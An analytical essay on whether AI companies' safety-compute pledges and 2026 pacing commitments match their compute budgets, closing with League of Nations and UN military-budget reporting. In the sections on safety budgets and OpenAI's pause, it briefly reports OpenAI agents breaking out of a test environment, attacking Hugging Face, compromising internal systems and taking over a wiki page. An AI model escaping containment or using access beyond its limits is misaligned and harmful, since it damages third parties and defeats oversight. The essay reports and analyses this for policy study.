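In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article for Fortune, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI reviews its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers can ask for extra chips between reviews. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published research on how a weaker AI model might control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

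The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom OpenAI then rehired. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, the boardroom dispute doesn't fully explain the shortage.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on the shortfall in a 2026 investigation for The New Yorker, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputed the researchers' belief that it was saving better hardware for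 work that made money. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon responded that the company's alignment team still exists and is one of its largest research programmes and one of the best supplied with compute. That may well be true in 2026, but it doesn't show what the earlier team received.

Most of these sources are anonymous. Some of The New Yorker's four may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be fully independent. But Leike complained under his own name, and nobody in either account said the team got what OpenAI had promised.

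### How much was 20 per cent?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The table shows what four readings of the pledge would have required, assuming for illustration that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of those chips in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
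| 5% a year for four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 20% of all the company's compute, if that doubles every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

Kahn's source mentioned the first three readings, though the exact figures in the third row are invented. The fourth is a common misreading. The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, but a 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, described the team as having 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute, and Tech Brew wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power.

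If OpenAI's total was still 100 units in the first year, a team with 1 to 2 per cent of it received one or two units. That is at most a tenth of what the first reading required and two-fifths of what the second required, but it satisfies the third. If the total had already doubled, the same percentages would be two to four units, closer to the five required by the second reading's even spread. The reported shortfall is therefore very large or fairly small, depending on a definition OpenAI never supplied.

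OpenAI could also have had a good reason to provide most of the compute late. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use far more compute to run it on a large scale. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a theoretical model of how an AI lab divides its chips, finds that concentrating safety compute early is usually better, because what researchers learn early reduces every later danger. Murati's reported remark is also hard to reconcile with a plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

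OpenAI also promised the compute to a problem rather than to a particular team, and expected "many teams to contribute", so disbanding one team did not strictly break the pledge. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could still count other teams' work towards the total. To check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, an outsider would need to know how many chip-hours it had secured by July 2023, when it meant to use them and which projects counted.

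The pledge was useful to OpenAI whether or not the company kept it. Leike told The New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". Employees could punish a broken promise by leaving, and at least six other safety researchers had left in the months before Kahn's article, though not necessarily for this reason. But under OpenAI's exit agreements, people who left risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, which made outsiders less likely to hear about a broken promise. Altman later said that OpenAI had never enforced these agreements and would change them.

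The company's internal record of refused requests was a better guide to the team's future than its public pledge. Outsiders learned of that record only after the team was gone.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In the same month as OpenAI's pledge, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well all 16 had kept these commitments by the end of 2024.

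The research team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shared information with governments or reported its models' limitations, and quoted the original text for each. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The team accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves, so a company with no published evidence for an indicator scored zero even if it had done what it promised.

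The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45. The early signatories had slightly more time to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues think these companies' existing business practices probably fitted the commitments better. The scores don't measure how much the promises changed companies' behaviour, because some would have done the same anyway.

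Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The paper's summary gives an average of 17 per cent for this commitment, while its results section gives 22.9 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets three points in the detailed scores but none in the summary. A company may have good reason to say little about its security, since a detailed description of its defences would help an attacker. But at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security measures in the study, so the others could probably have said more.

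The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-made sound and images. Many companies earned those points automatically because they didn't make models that produce either.

Very little of this concerns money. One indicator covers whether a company advances AI safety research, and 12 of the 16 companies received the point. The White House text specifies no amount, so a company with a handful of safety researchers could earn the same point as one that gave its safety researchers a fifth of its chips. OpenAI received the point and ranked first overall seven months after disbanding its Superalignment team. Kahn's report could not affect OpenAI's score because the study excluded journalism.

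The indicator closest to a test of funding is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. The researchers judged this partly by whether the company gave those teams adequate resources or authority. OpenAI failed, and only Google and Inflection passed, both because of the authority they had given their teams.

The scoring was also generous when a company's actions conflicted. Meta received credit for partnering with two charities to protect children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. A high score is good evidence that a company documents its safety work, but it only weakly suggests that the company spends enough on that work. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and require companies to publish proof, for example in a report six months after signing.

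### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was to stop work under certain conditions, rather than to fund safety research. Its first scaling policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Keeping that promise could have severely hurt its business, because competitors might have overtaken it during the pause.

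Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor reported that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

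Anthropic kept some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are taking similar precautions. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and aimed to have outsiders review the reports. It introduced a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets but "not hard commitments". One goal is to "resource and complete" ambitious security research, but the policy sets no amount of money or compute for it.

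In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has largely given up firm barriers to releasing models and will instead rely on arguments that it judges reasonable itself. He still thought that withdrawing the commitment openly was more honest than quietly breaking it later.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company might achieve little, but the same argument applied in 2023, when the company made its promise. That promise was informative because it held even if competitors kept going. Still, Anthropic did not break its word in the way critics allege OpenAI did. Its new policy says that a situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to act on it.

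Anyone relying on the text of such a policy also has to keep checking it for changes. Anthropic's version list shows three further revisions between February and the end of May 2026.

Public financial news gave little warning that Anthropic would drop its safety pledge. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) notes that the change came as the company secured $30 billion in new funding. Investors who put in that much presumably expect continued growth, which would make a pause more awkward. But the old policy allowed Anthropic to raise money and train larger models as long as its protections kept up, so the funding was consistent with either keeping the pledge or dropping it. The company's prospectus, which included figures on compute, appeared only months later.

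Comparing Anthropic's spending on training compute with its spending on the protections for the next level might have worked better. If compute spending had been growing much faster, an outsider could have predicted that the company would soon have to slow down, catch up or rewrite the rule, but not which it would choose.

### What share goes to safety?

The available estimates of safety's share differ mainly because they count different things. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an AI company's disclosure. In it, 64 per cent of compute goes to research and development that makes models more capable, 4 per cent to other research, including safety, and another 4 per cent to safeguard classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's use for signs of danger. Most of the rest serves customers.

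Gan defines safety research as work that makes models less likely to cause harm, and assumes it gets 5 per cent. Gan also cites one leading lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. That figure combines safety research with the training of new models, so it is almost no help in estimating safety's share.

*Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page from EA Crux Project, estimates worldwide spending on AI safety at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, which would be roughly 1 per cent of the more than $100 billion invested in capabilities. It is the weakest of these sources, and the page notes that the result depends heavily on the definition of safety spending.

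OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a much larger percentage for a narrower activity. It estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) being monitored. If the monitored work used a tenth of a company's chips, monitoring would need about 2 per cent of the total. The 20 per cent estimate is unrelated to the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised in 2023.

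| Estimate | What counts as safety | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, 2023–24 | One team's research on controlling future systems | Four insiders |
| 4% of a company's compute, or 8% with safeguard classifiers | Research that doesn't add capability, and screening for misuse | Invented example |
| 5% of a lab's compute | Research that makes models less likely to cause harm | Assumption in a model |
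| About 1% of capabilities investment, worldwide | Depends on the definition | Wiki estimate |
| About 20% of monitored inference | Watching models for dangerous behaviour | OpenAI's own estimate |

In Larsen and Dean's example, counting the classifiers as safety work doubles the safety share even though no chips are reassigned. People also disagree about which research to count. The OpenAI employee roon sees work on detecting deceptive behaviour and supervising models' reasoning as a continuation of what the Superalignment team did. Mowshowitz considers the work worthwhile but thinks it mostly improves current and near-future models, and doubts that it would be enough to control superhuman ones. Two auditors who held these different views could report very different totals for the same projects. Counting staff or published papers instead would not solve the problem, because someone would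 still have to decide which ones to include.

Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Larsen and Dean's example, research other than capabilities work uses about 6 per cent of all research compute. If real companies resemble the example, they are far below a third, even when all of that research is counted as safety work.

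### Why a larger safety budget may not mean safer conduct

A safety budget can grow because a company's models have become more dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research systems and that a swarm of them had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models used tools. An outsider who saw only the extra spending might have concluded that the company had become more cautious of its own accord.

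Budgets also don't show how a company behaves when something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. Disclosing the incident would have cost almost nothing, so the company's spending would not show whether it had done so.

Some safety research also improves the product. Patell and Guest, for example, expect developers to want obedient models anyway. If a company counts all such work as safety spending, its safety budget may rise while it develops powerful models just as quickly.

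A safety budget can grow without any change in a lab's priorities. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so safety researchers with a fixed 5 per cent share also get twice as much. The lab could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety compute, although it would also have doubled the compute for making models more powerful.

The source of extra safety compute matters too. If a lab takes it from customers, more powerful models still arrive on the same dates. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent when the lab develops AI at full speed. Moving a limited amount of compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers this substantially, but only to 51 per cent. These probabilities are assumptions about risk, not forecasts.

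Safety decisions that sharply reduce a model's compute can be missing from a safety budget. In August 2026 OpenAI moved Astra, a new model with strong hacking abilities, into more secure computing environments. Over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. An auditor would have needed to check compute allocation across all models, as well as safety spending, to see both the restriction on Astra and the increase for other models.

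## Do compute budgets fit the 2026 pledges to slow frontier AI?

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together. Six weeks later Anthropic, which he runs, published a share prospectus disclosing roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy or lease computing capacity. Whether these spending commitments conflict with his call depends on what he promised, which was less than the essay's title suggests.

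### What the companies promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, and thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce such risks. But pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he believed companies could slow down without losing commercial advantage or the American lead.

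The plan has three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first by itself:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This requires rivals to take part and, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, governments to help.
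- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the last step in November as working with China on safety while keeping American export controls. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI, including by how much and for how long. Without an answer, a company could justify almost any chip purchase as necessary to protect the lead.

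*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favourably. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and says all three agreed within hours. Neither mentions a promise by any of them to train less or release more slowly, so later spending by OpenAI, xAI or Google can't break one.

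Six companies signed an accord on 29 September at a White House meeting with President Trump. Amodei signed for Anthropic, as did the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI for their companies, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a four-point safety plan. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have internal teams make sure the controls work, hire an independent external auditor, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. China National Radio reports that they also agreed to watch for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to develop standards. It cites American reports that the text contains no penalties.

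None of the accord's four points limits the speed of development or the use of compute. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Since a signatory could double its chips the next day and still comply, the document to compare with spending is Amodei's essay, in which slowing down is conditional, rather than the accord.

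### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator on 26 October. A prospectus is a more reliable statement of a company's plans than an essay, because investors can sue over false or misleading claims in it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the main commitments.

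| Commitment | Sum | When signed, according to Forlini |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity starting in 2026 or 2027 | $417bn | 31 December 2025 |
| Capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | $125bn–$150bn | No date given |
| Access to SpaceX's chips until 2029 | Up to $120.5bn | May to October 2026 |
| Five-year leases for Anthropic's own data centre programme | $125.2bn | From about 30 September 2026 |

If none of these overlap, they total between $788 billion and $813 billion, which is consistent with the figure of roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the total from the same filing at up to $750 billion. An amended filing a week later gave $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At its third-quarter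 rate of revenue, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in that much, though some of the contracts run for up to 20 years.

By Forlini's dates, Anthropic signed contracts for at least half the total before Amodei proposed slowing down, which is a partial defence of the company. But it signed the latest SpaceX deals afterwards, and it began signing the data centre leases about 18 days after the essay appeared. Such leases take months to negotiate, so Anthropic almost certainly began talks by 12 September, but it could still have declined to sign.

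### Does most of the compute serve customers?

Another defence is that Anthropic needs the chips to answer customers' questions, which need not make its models more capable. Demand has grown, with revenue reaching $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

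The accounts nevertheless contradict the claim that customers used most of the compute. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in those six months, and Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion. That leaves about 73 per cent for everything else, the same share Gan took from one leading lab's accounts. Kahn adds that the cost of serving customers had risen by 135 per cent in a year, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44 per cent of that period's $2.334 billion compute bill. Spending on compute for other purposes therefore grew about fivefold in a year, from $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion, while spending on compute for customers more than doubled.

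These sums are approximate, because companies may record the cost of serving free users under another heading. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research. That figure exceeds the total compute bill, so it must include other costs, possibly researchers' pay.

Spending kept rising after June. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, up from about $3.3 billion in the first. In the third, revenue reached $17.0 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which Rijo links to $5 billion of short-term compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports slower growth and higher costs. Short-term compute is better evidence of a company's current plans than a 20-year contract, because a company that wanted less could stop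 renting it. But the quarter ended 18 days after the essay, so Anthropic decided on nearly all of this spending before the essay came out.

The spending categories that Kahn and EconoTimes report from the prospectus don't separate safety research from work on more capable models. Investors can use the figures to estimate how much compute went to customers, but they can't tell whether the rest made Claude safer or more powerful. The November amendment added text about AI safety, according to Rijo, but investors would still need a figure for safety spending.

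### What a total can settle

Epoch AI, a research institute, made a similar breakdown for OpenAI in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025). The institute estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and about $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and other development work, and only a minority went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

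Epoch's figures and Anthropic's accounts show that serving customers can make up less than half of a leading company's compute spending. Epoch's estimate also shows that a company could cut back its largest training runs and still use most of its research compute to make AI more capable. Neither breakdown shows how much of the research concerned safety, and Epoch's covers only one company, in a year when AI did much less of the research than it does now.

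Future totals will be no easier to interpret. Suppose Anthropic starts with its compute split from the first half of 2026 and grows from 100 units of compute to 300.

| Use | Now | Tripled, with other uses held level | Tripled, with the same split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 27 | 227 | 81 |
| Everything else | 73 | 73 | 219 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 300 |

Spending would be the same in both futures, and so would the headlines about a contradiction. Only the first future, in which research gets no more chips than before, might be a slowdown, and it might not be, because better methods let researchers do more with the same chips.

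Running models is also becoming harder to distinguish from improving them. When Claude writes code for Anthropic's next model, the chips it runs on do the same kind of work as when it writes code for a bank. An accountant who classed all the computing used to run models as customer service would miss AI building its successors, which was Amodei's main worry. Larsen and Dean's proposal for audited compute disclosures would at least separate research from service.

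### The case for a contradiction

David Sacks, who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for government. No law stops a company from training its next model more slowly, and Amodei's own argument implies that some company should. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Trent argues that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there from competitors.

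The dare is a weak test of whether Anthropic sincerely wants a joint slowdown. Amodei had said from the start that slowing down depended on others, so Anthropic would refuse either way.

Amodei also has a reason for staying near the front. In November he argued that good safety practices spread through the industry more strongly when the leading company adopts them, but conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages other companies to race as well, and that Anthropic's safety standards aren't high enough to make it worthwhile.

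Beyond the size of the compute bill, the prospectus conflicts more specifically with Amodei's essays on using AI to improve AI. According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to "close the loop" in this way, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. Amodei wrote in September that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed a legal speed limit to prevent its full form. The statements can be reconciled if Anthropic means to pursue a limited version under supervision, but the company sounds keener in the prospectus than in the essays. The documents agree on pacing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will admit evaluators but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does.

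The commitments may also make it harder for Anthropic to slow down later, whatever Amodei wants now. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much its customers use, and many of them can leave at short notice. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations. The SpaceX deals alone could cost about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spread the full amount evenly over three and a half years. In the second quarter, it was spending at a rate of about $22 billion a year on all its compute. If an industry agreement came in 2028 and customers bought less because new models arrived more slowly, Anthropic would still have to pay.

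Shareholders would have little power to stop Anthropic from slowing down. The founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake generally has the right to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated public purpose against profit. Its leaders can therefore accept lower growth, and they can't easily blame outside investors if they don't. However, control of the votes wouldn't release the company from its leases with suppliers.

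### The large technology companies

The sums are even larger for the companies that own the data centres. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 by Tom's Hardware's count. Companies that expected the industry to need much less compute would be unlikely to invest this much.

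Of the four companies, only Google's parent Alphabet and Meta have an executive who signed the White House accord; Amazon and Microsoft do not. The accord sets no limit on speed. Hassabis approved of Amodei's idea, but he doesn't set Alphabet's capital budget. The figures are good evidence that no slowdown is imminent, but they do little to show that any of the four has broken its word.

Adding these budgets to Anthropic's commitments would also count many chips twice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build data centres and rent capacity to Anthropic, so the same chip can appear as capital spending in their accounts and as a compute commitment in Anthropic's. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Their capital budgets include buildings and equipment for other customers, and Amazon's also includes warehouses.

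### Two decisions that cost OpenAI something

In August 2026, OpenAI paused training and moved its Astra model into more secure computing environments. It paused before Amodei's essay and without waiting for competitors, which is closer to what Sacks demanded than anything in the September pledges. Holding back its strongest model puts a company at a disadvantage when rivals are releasing theirs.

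An outsider who saw only OpenAI's total compute bill might not have detected the pause, because the company gave more chips to other models while it cut those for Astra-class models. On The Next Web's figures, the two changes would have cancelled out and left the bill unchanged if Astra-class models had previously held about 22.5 per cent of the chips.

OpenAI also had reasons to pause that would have applied to a less cautious company. Its agents had attacked another firm weeks earlier, and leaving the same security weaknesses in place could have led to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The pause is therefore moderate evidence that OpenAI will slow down after a serious accident, and weaker evidence that it would slow down to prevent one.

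OpenAI has also put off its share offering, which Parekh (2026), writing in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* in October, said was now expected in 2027. The delay could be a sign of restraint, since it postpones money that could buy chips, and a public company may find it harder to explain a slowdown to shareholders. But commercial motives are at least as plausible. Parekh judged that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI for the moment, so an offering now would invite an unfavourable comparison. Investors were also becoming nervous about the cost of AI. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in three data centre companies, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, fell by more than 30 per cent in October.

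In September, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic's decision not to delay is a fair test of its priorities, because it could have postponed the offering without an agreement with rivals, but it does not show whether the company kept its pledge, which never mentioned the offering. Anthropic could also answer that a company short of money would have less influence over any agreement.

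### What had changed by December

Anthropic kept the one promise in the essay that didn't depend on others. In an October update, it said it had given six people from the evaluation group METR access like that of its employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Amodei compares such arrangements to bank supervision, but Karpf doubts they will achieve much because METR, unlike bank supervisors, cannot call on serious government penalties.

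The proposal to slow down became more detailed but remained non-binding. Amodei's November essay set out five elements of a possible law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. It also described voluntary "first steps" by Anthropic towards following them, while calling a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei welcomed a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had announced in September. The hotline may help with accidents, but it does not limit training in either country.

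Despite the pledges to slow frontier AI, Anthropic's reported commitments grew from roughly $800 billion to $895.4 billion between its two filings, and on 19 November it went ahead with a share offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. The company had listed infrastructure among the possible uses of the proceeds. Anthropic has not yet reported results for the October-to-December quarter, the first to fall entirely after the essay.

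## What happened when states tried to limit or check each other's military budgets?

Disputes over what counts as research, or which year a purchase belongs to, are much older than AI companies. In the 1930s, and again from 1973, governments discussed limiting military budgets. Under such a limit, overspending would have been a breach whatever the money was for. Neither attempt led to a limit, but both produced standard forms for reporting military spending, one of which the United Nations (UN) still uses.

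### The League of Nations examines the accounts

The League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, began publishing members' defence budgets in a yearbook in 1924. By the time its disarmament conference opened in Geneva in 1932, diplomats had drafted a treaty that would cap each country's yearly military spending. The cap was meant to reinforce limits on weapons, because a country allowed a fixed number of guns could still spend more to build better ones.

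In March 1932 the conference appointed a technical committee to find out whether anyone could check such a cap. The League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933) describes what it asked of each government:

- its latest audited accounts and the budget for the same year
- a "Model Statement", which sorted military spending under standard headings
- a reconciliation table, showing how officials had moved each figure from their own accounts into the standard form.

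Of the 60 states at the conference, 29 sent complete papers, and the committee finished examining 19 of them in about 130 full meetings. It asked some governments as many as 300 or 400 questions. The 29 states accounted for about 90 per cent of the world's military spending, so the poor response mattered less than it might seem. But France, Belgium and Romania, which did cooperate, had published no audited accounts for several years.

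The committee concluded that supervisors could check a country's total spending quite accurately, because most of the money went through defence ministries and appeared under its own headings. The detailed figures, which revealed the most about a country's weapons, would have been the hardest to check. The United States and Japan did not account separately for all their spending on air forces, and some countries stored and repaired weapons in the same depots as other supplies.

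Members also looked for loopholes. If the cap applied to payments, a government could take delivery of weapons one year and pay for them the next, so the committee proposed counting unpaid deliveries against the limit. It accepted that a spending cap could not stop a country from using supplies it had already stored. Checks would also be slow, because some states could not produce a statement based on audited accounts until at least 14 months after the financial year ended. The Italian and German members warned that if the limit applied to an average over several years, the final check might come six or seven years late.

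### Why the League's plan failed

When the committee reported in April 1933, its American member considered spending limits impracticable for the time being but thought publishing budgets was feasible and useful. The German, Italian and Japanese members wanted four or five years of publication before anyone reconsidered limits. Germany left the conference that October. The committee then drafted a treaty on publication alone, and the conference adopted a resolution about it on 11 June 1934, according to the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1936).

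The League's Assembly tried to revive the draft in September 1937. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that by early October, 19 of the 61 states consulted had said whether they would accept it in principle, some with important reservations (Hansard (1937)). Britain would accept only if the principal military powers did too. That was unlikely, since Germany and Japan had both announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League. The treaty never came into force.

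The technical problems help explain why governments rejected a spending limit, but not why they failed to agree even on publication. Christian Lange, a Norwegian delegate, told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the conference had failed politically, although its technical work was thorough and valuable. A New Zealand delegation report, digitised by the National Library of New Zealand, records his speech.

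### From a 10 per cent cut to a UN form

In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that it and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent and give part of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly endorsed the proposal in one resolution (United Nations, *Reduction of military budgets*, 1988) and set up an expert study in another.

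Britain had not supported the cut. A minister explained in 1977 that the resolution did not account for differences in how countries calculated their budgets or for the lack of information about some of them (Hansard (1977)). The objection was sound, because a government that published only a fifth of its military spending could cut that fifth by 10 per cent and increase the rest unnoticed.

The experts therefore turned to making budgets comparable. By 1976 they had designed a standard form, which 14 states with different budget systems later tested. In 1980 the General Assembly recommended that all members complete it every year, and the system began operating in 1981.

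According to an assessment by the United Nations (2010) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which estimates military spending worldwide, the form's purpose then changed. Western governments wanted comparable figures before they would negotiate cuts, and the Soviet Union and its allies rejected that condition. Diplomats did not adopt even principles for reducing budgets until 1989. By 1994 the General Assembly was treating the reports purely as a way to build trust, although the form was unchanged and had been designed to identify possible cuts in the budgets of heavily armed states.

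### What governments report, and how many do

The full form is a grid whose columns cover strategic, land, naval and air forces, central support and command, paramilitary forces, and military assistance. Its rows cover operating costs, procurement and construction, and research and development, each with subdivisions. A reader can see how much a country spent on research for its air force, but not whether the money went to a transport aircraft or an armed drone. The figures cover the latest year with available data, so they describe past choices. Since 2002, governments have been able to file a simpler version that lists only land, naval and air forces and the broad types of spending.

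The table combines figures from the 2010 assessment, a 2022 SIPRI guide and the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditure* (2025).

| Period | Governments filing |
|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 23 a year on average |
| 1991–2000 | 32 a year on average |
| 2002 | 81, the highest number up to 2022 |
| Reports on 2019 spending | 47 |
| Reports on 2020 spending | 43 |
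| 2025 | 62 |

The 62 governments that reported in 2025 were about a third of the UN's members. Only 23 used the full form. Another 23 used the simple one, seven gave a single total, eight reported that they had no military spending, and one used a different format.

Secrecy does not explain most of the gaps. SIPRI found that 152 of the 168 states whose spending it estimated for 2021 published their military budgets at home. The 2010 assessment looked at 90 states that had filed at most once for 2002 to 2008. Sixteen had put fairly detailed figures online, but 46 had published only a single total there or nothing at all. The assessment suggests that some governments lacked the staff to complete the form or saw little point in it. Many of them did report military spending to the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, possibly because those institutions could offer money in return.

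When UN filings differ from SIPRI's data, it is usually because a government has left something out. Military pensions are the most common omission, followed by support, administration and command, and then paramilitary forces. But agreement between the two is weak evidence that a filing is honest. SIPRI generally accepts official national figures unless it has convincing information to the contrary, so both numbers may come from the same finance ministry.

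### Why the totals are hard to compare

Prices and exchange rates caused the League's committee the most obvious trouble. In its hypothetical example, Britain spent £100 million and France 12.5 billion francs in the year to September 1931, and both spent the same amounts the following year. Britain stopped tying the pound to gold in September 1931 and the pound fell, but prices inside both countries changed little, so each could have bought about the same quantity of arms in both years. Converting the budgets into a common currency would nevertheless make Britain's spending appear to have fallen relative to France's.

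| Currency used | Apparent change in British spending | Apparent change in French spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds | None | Up 38.6% |
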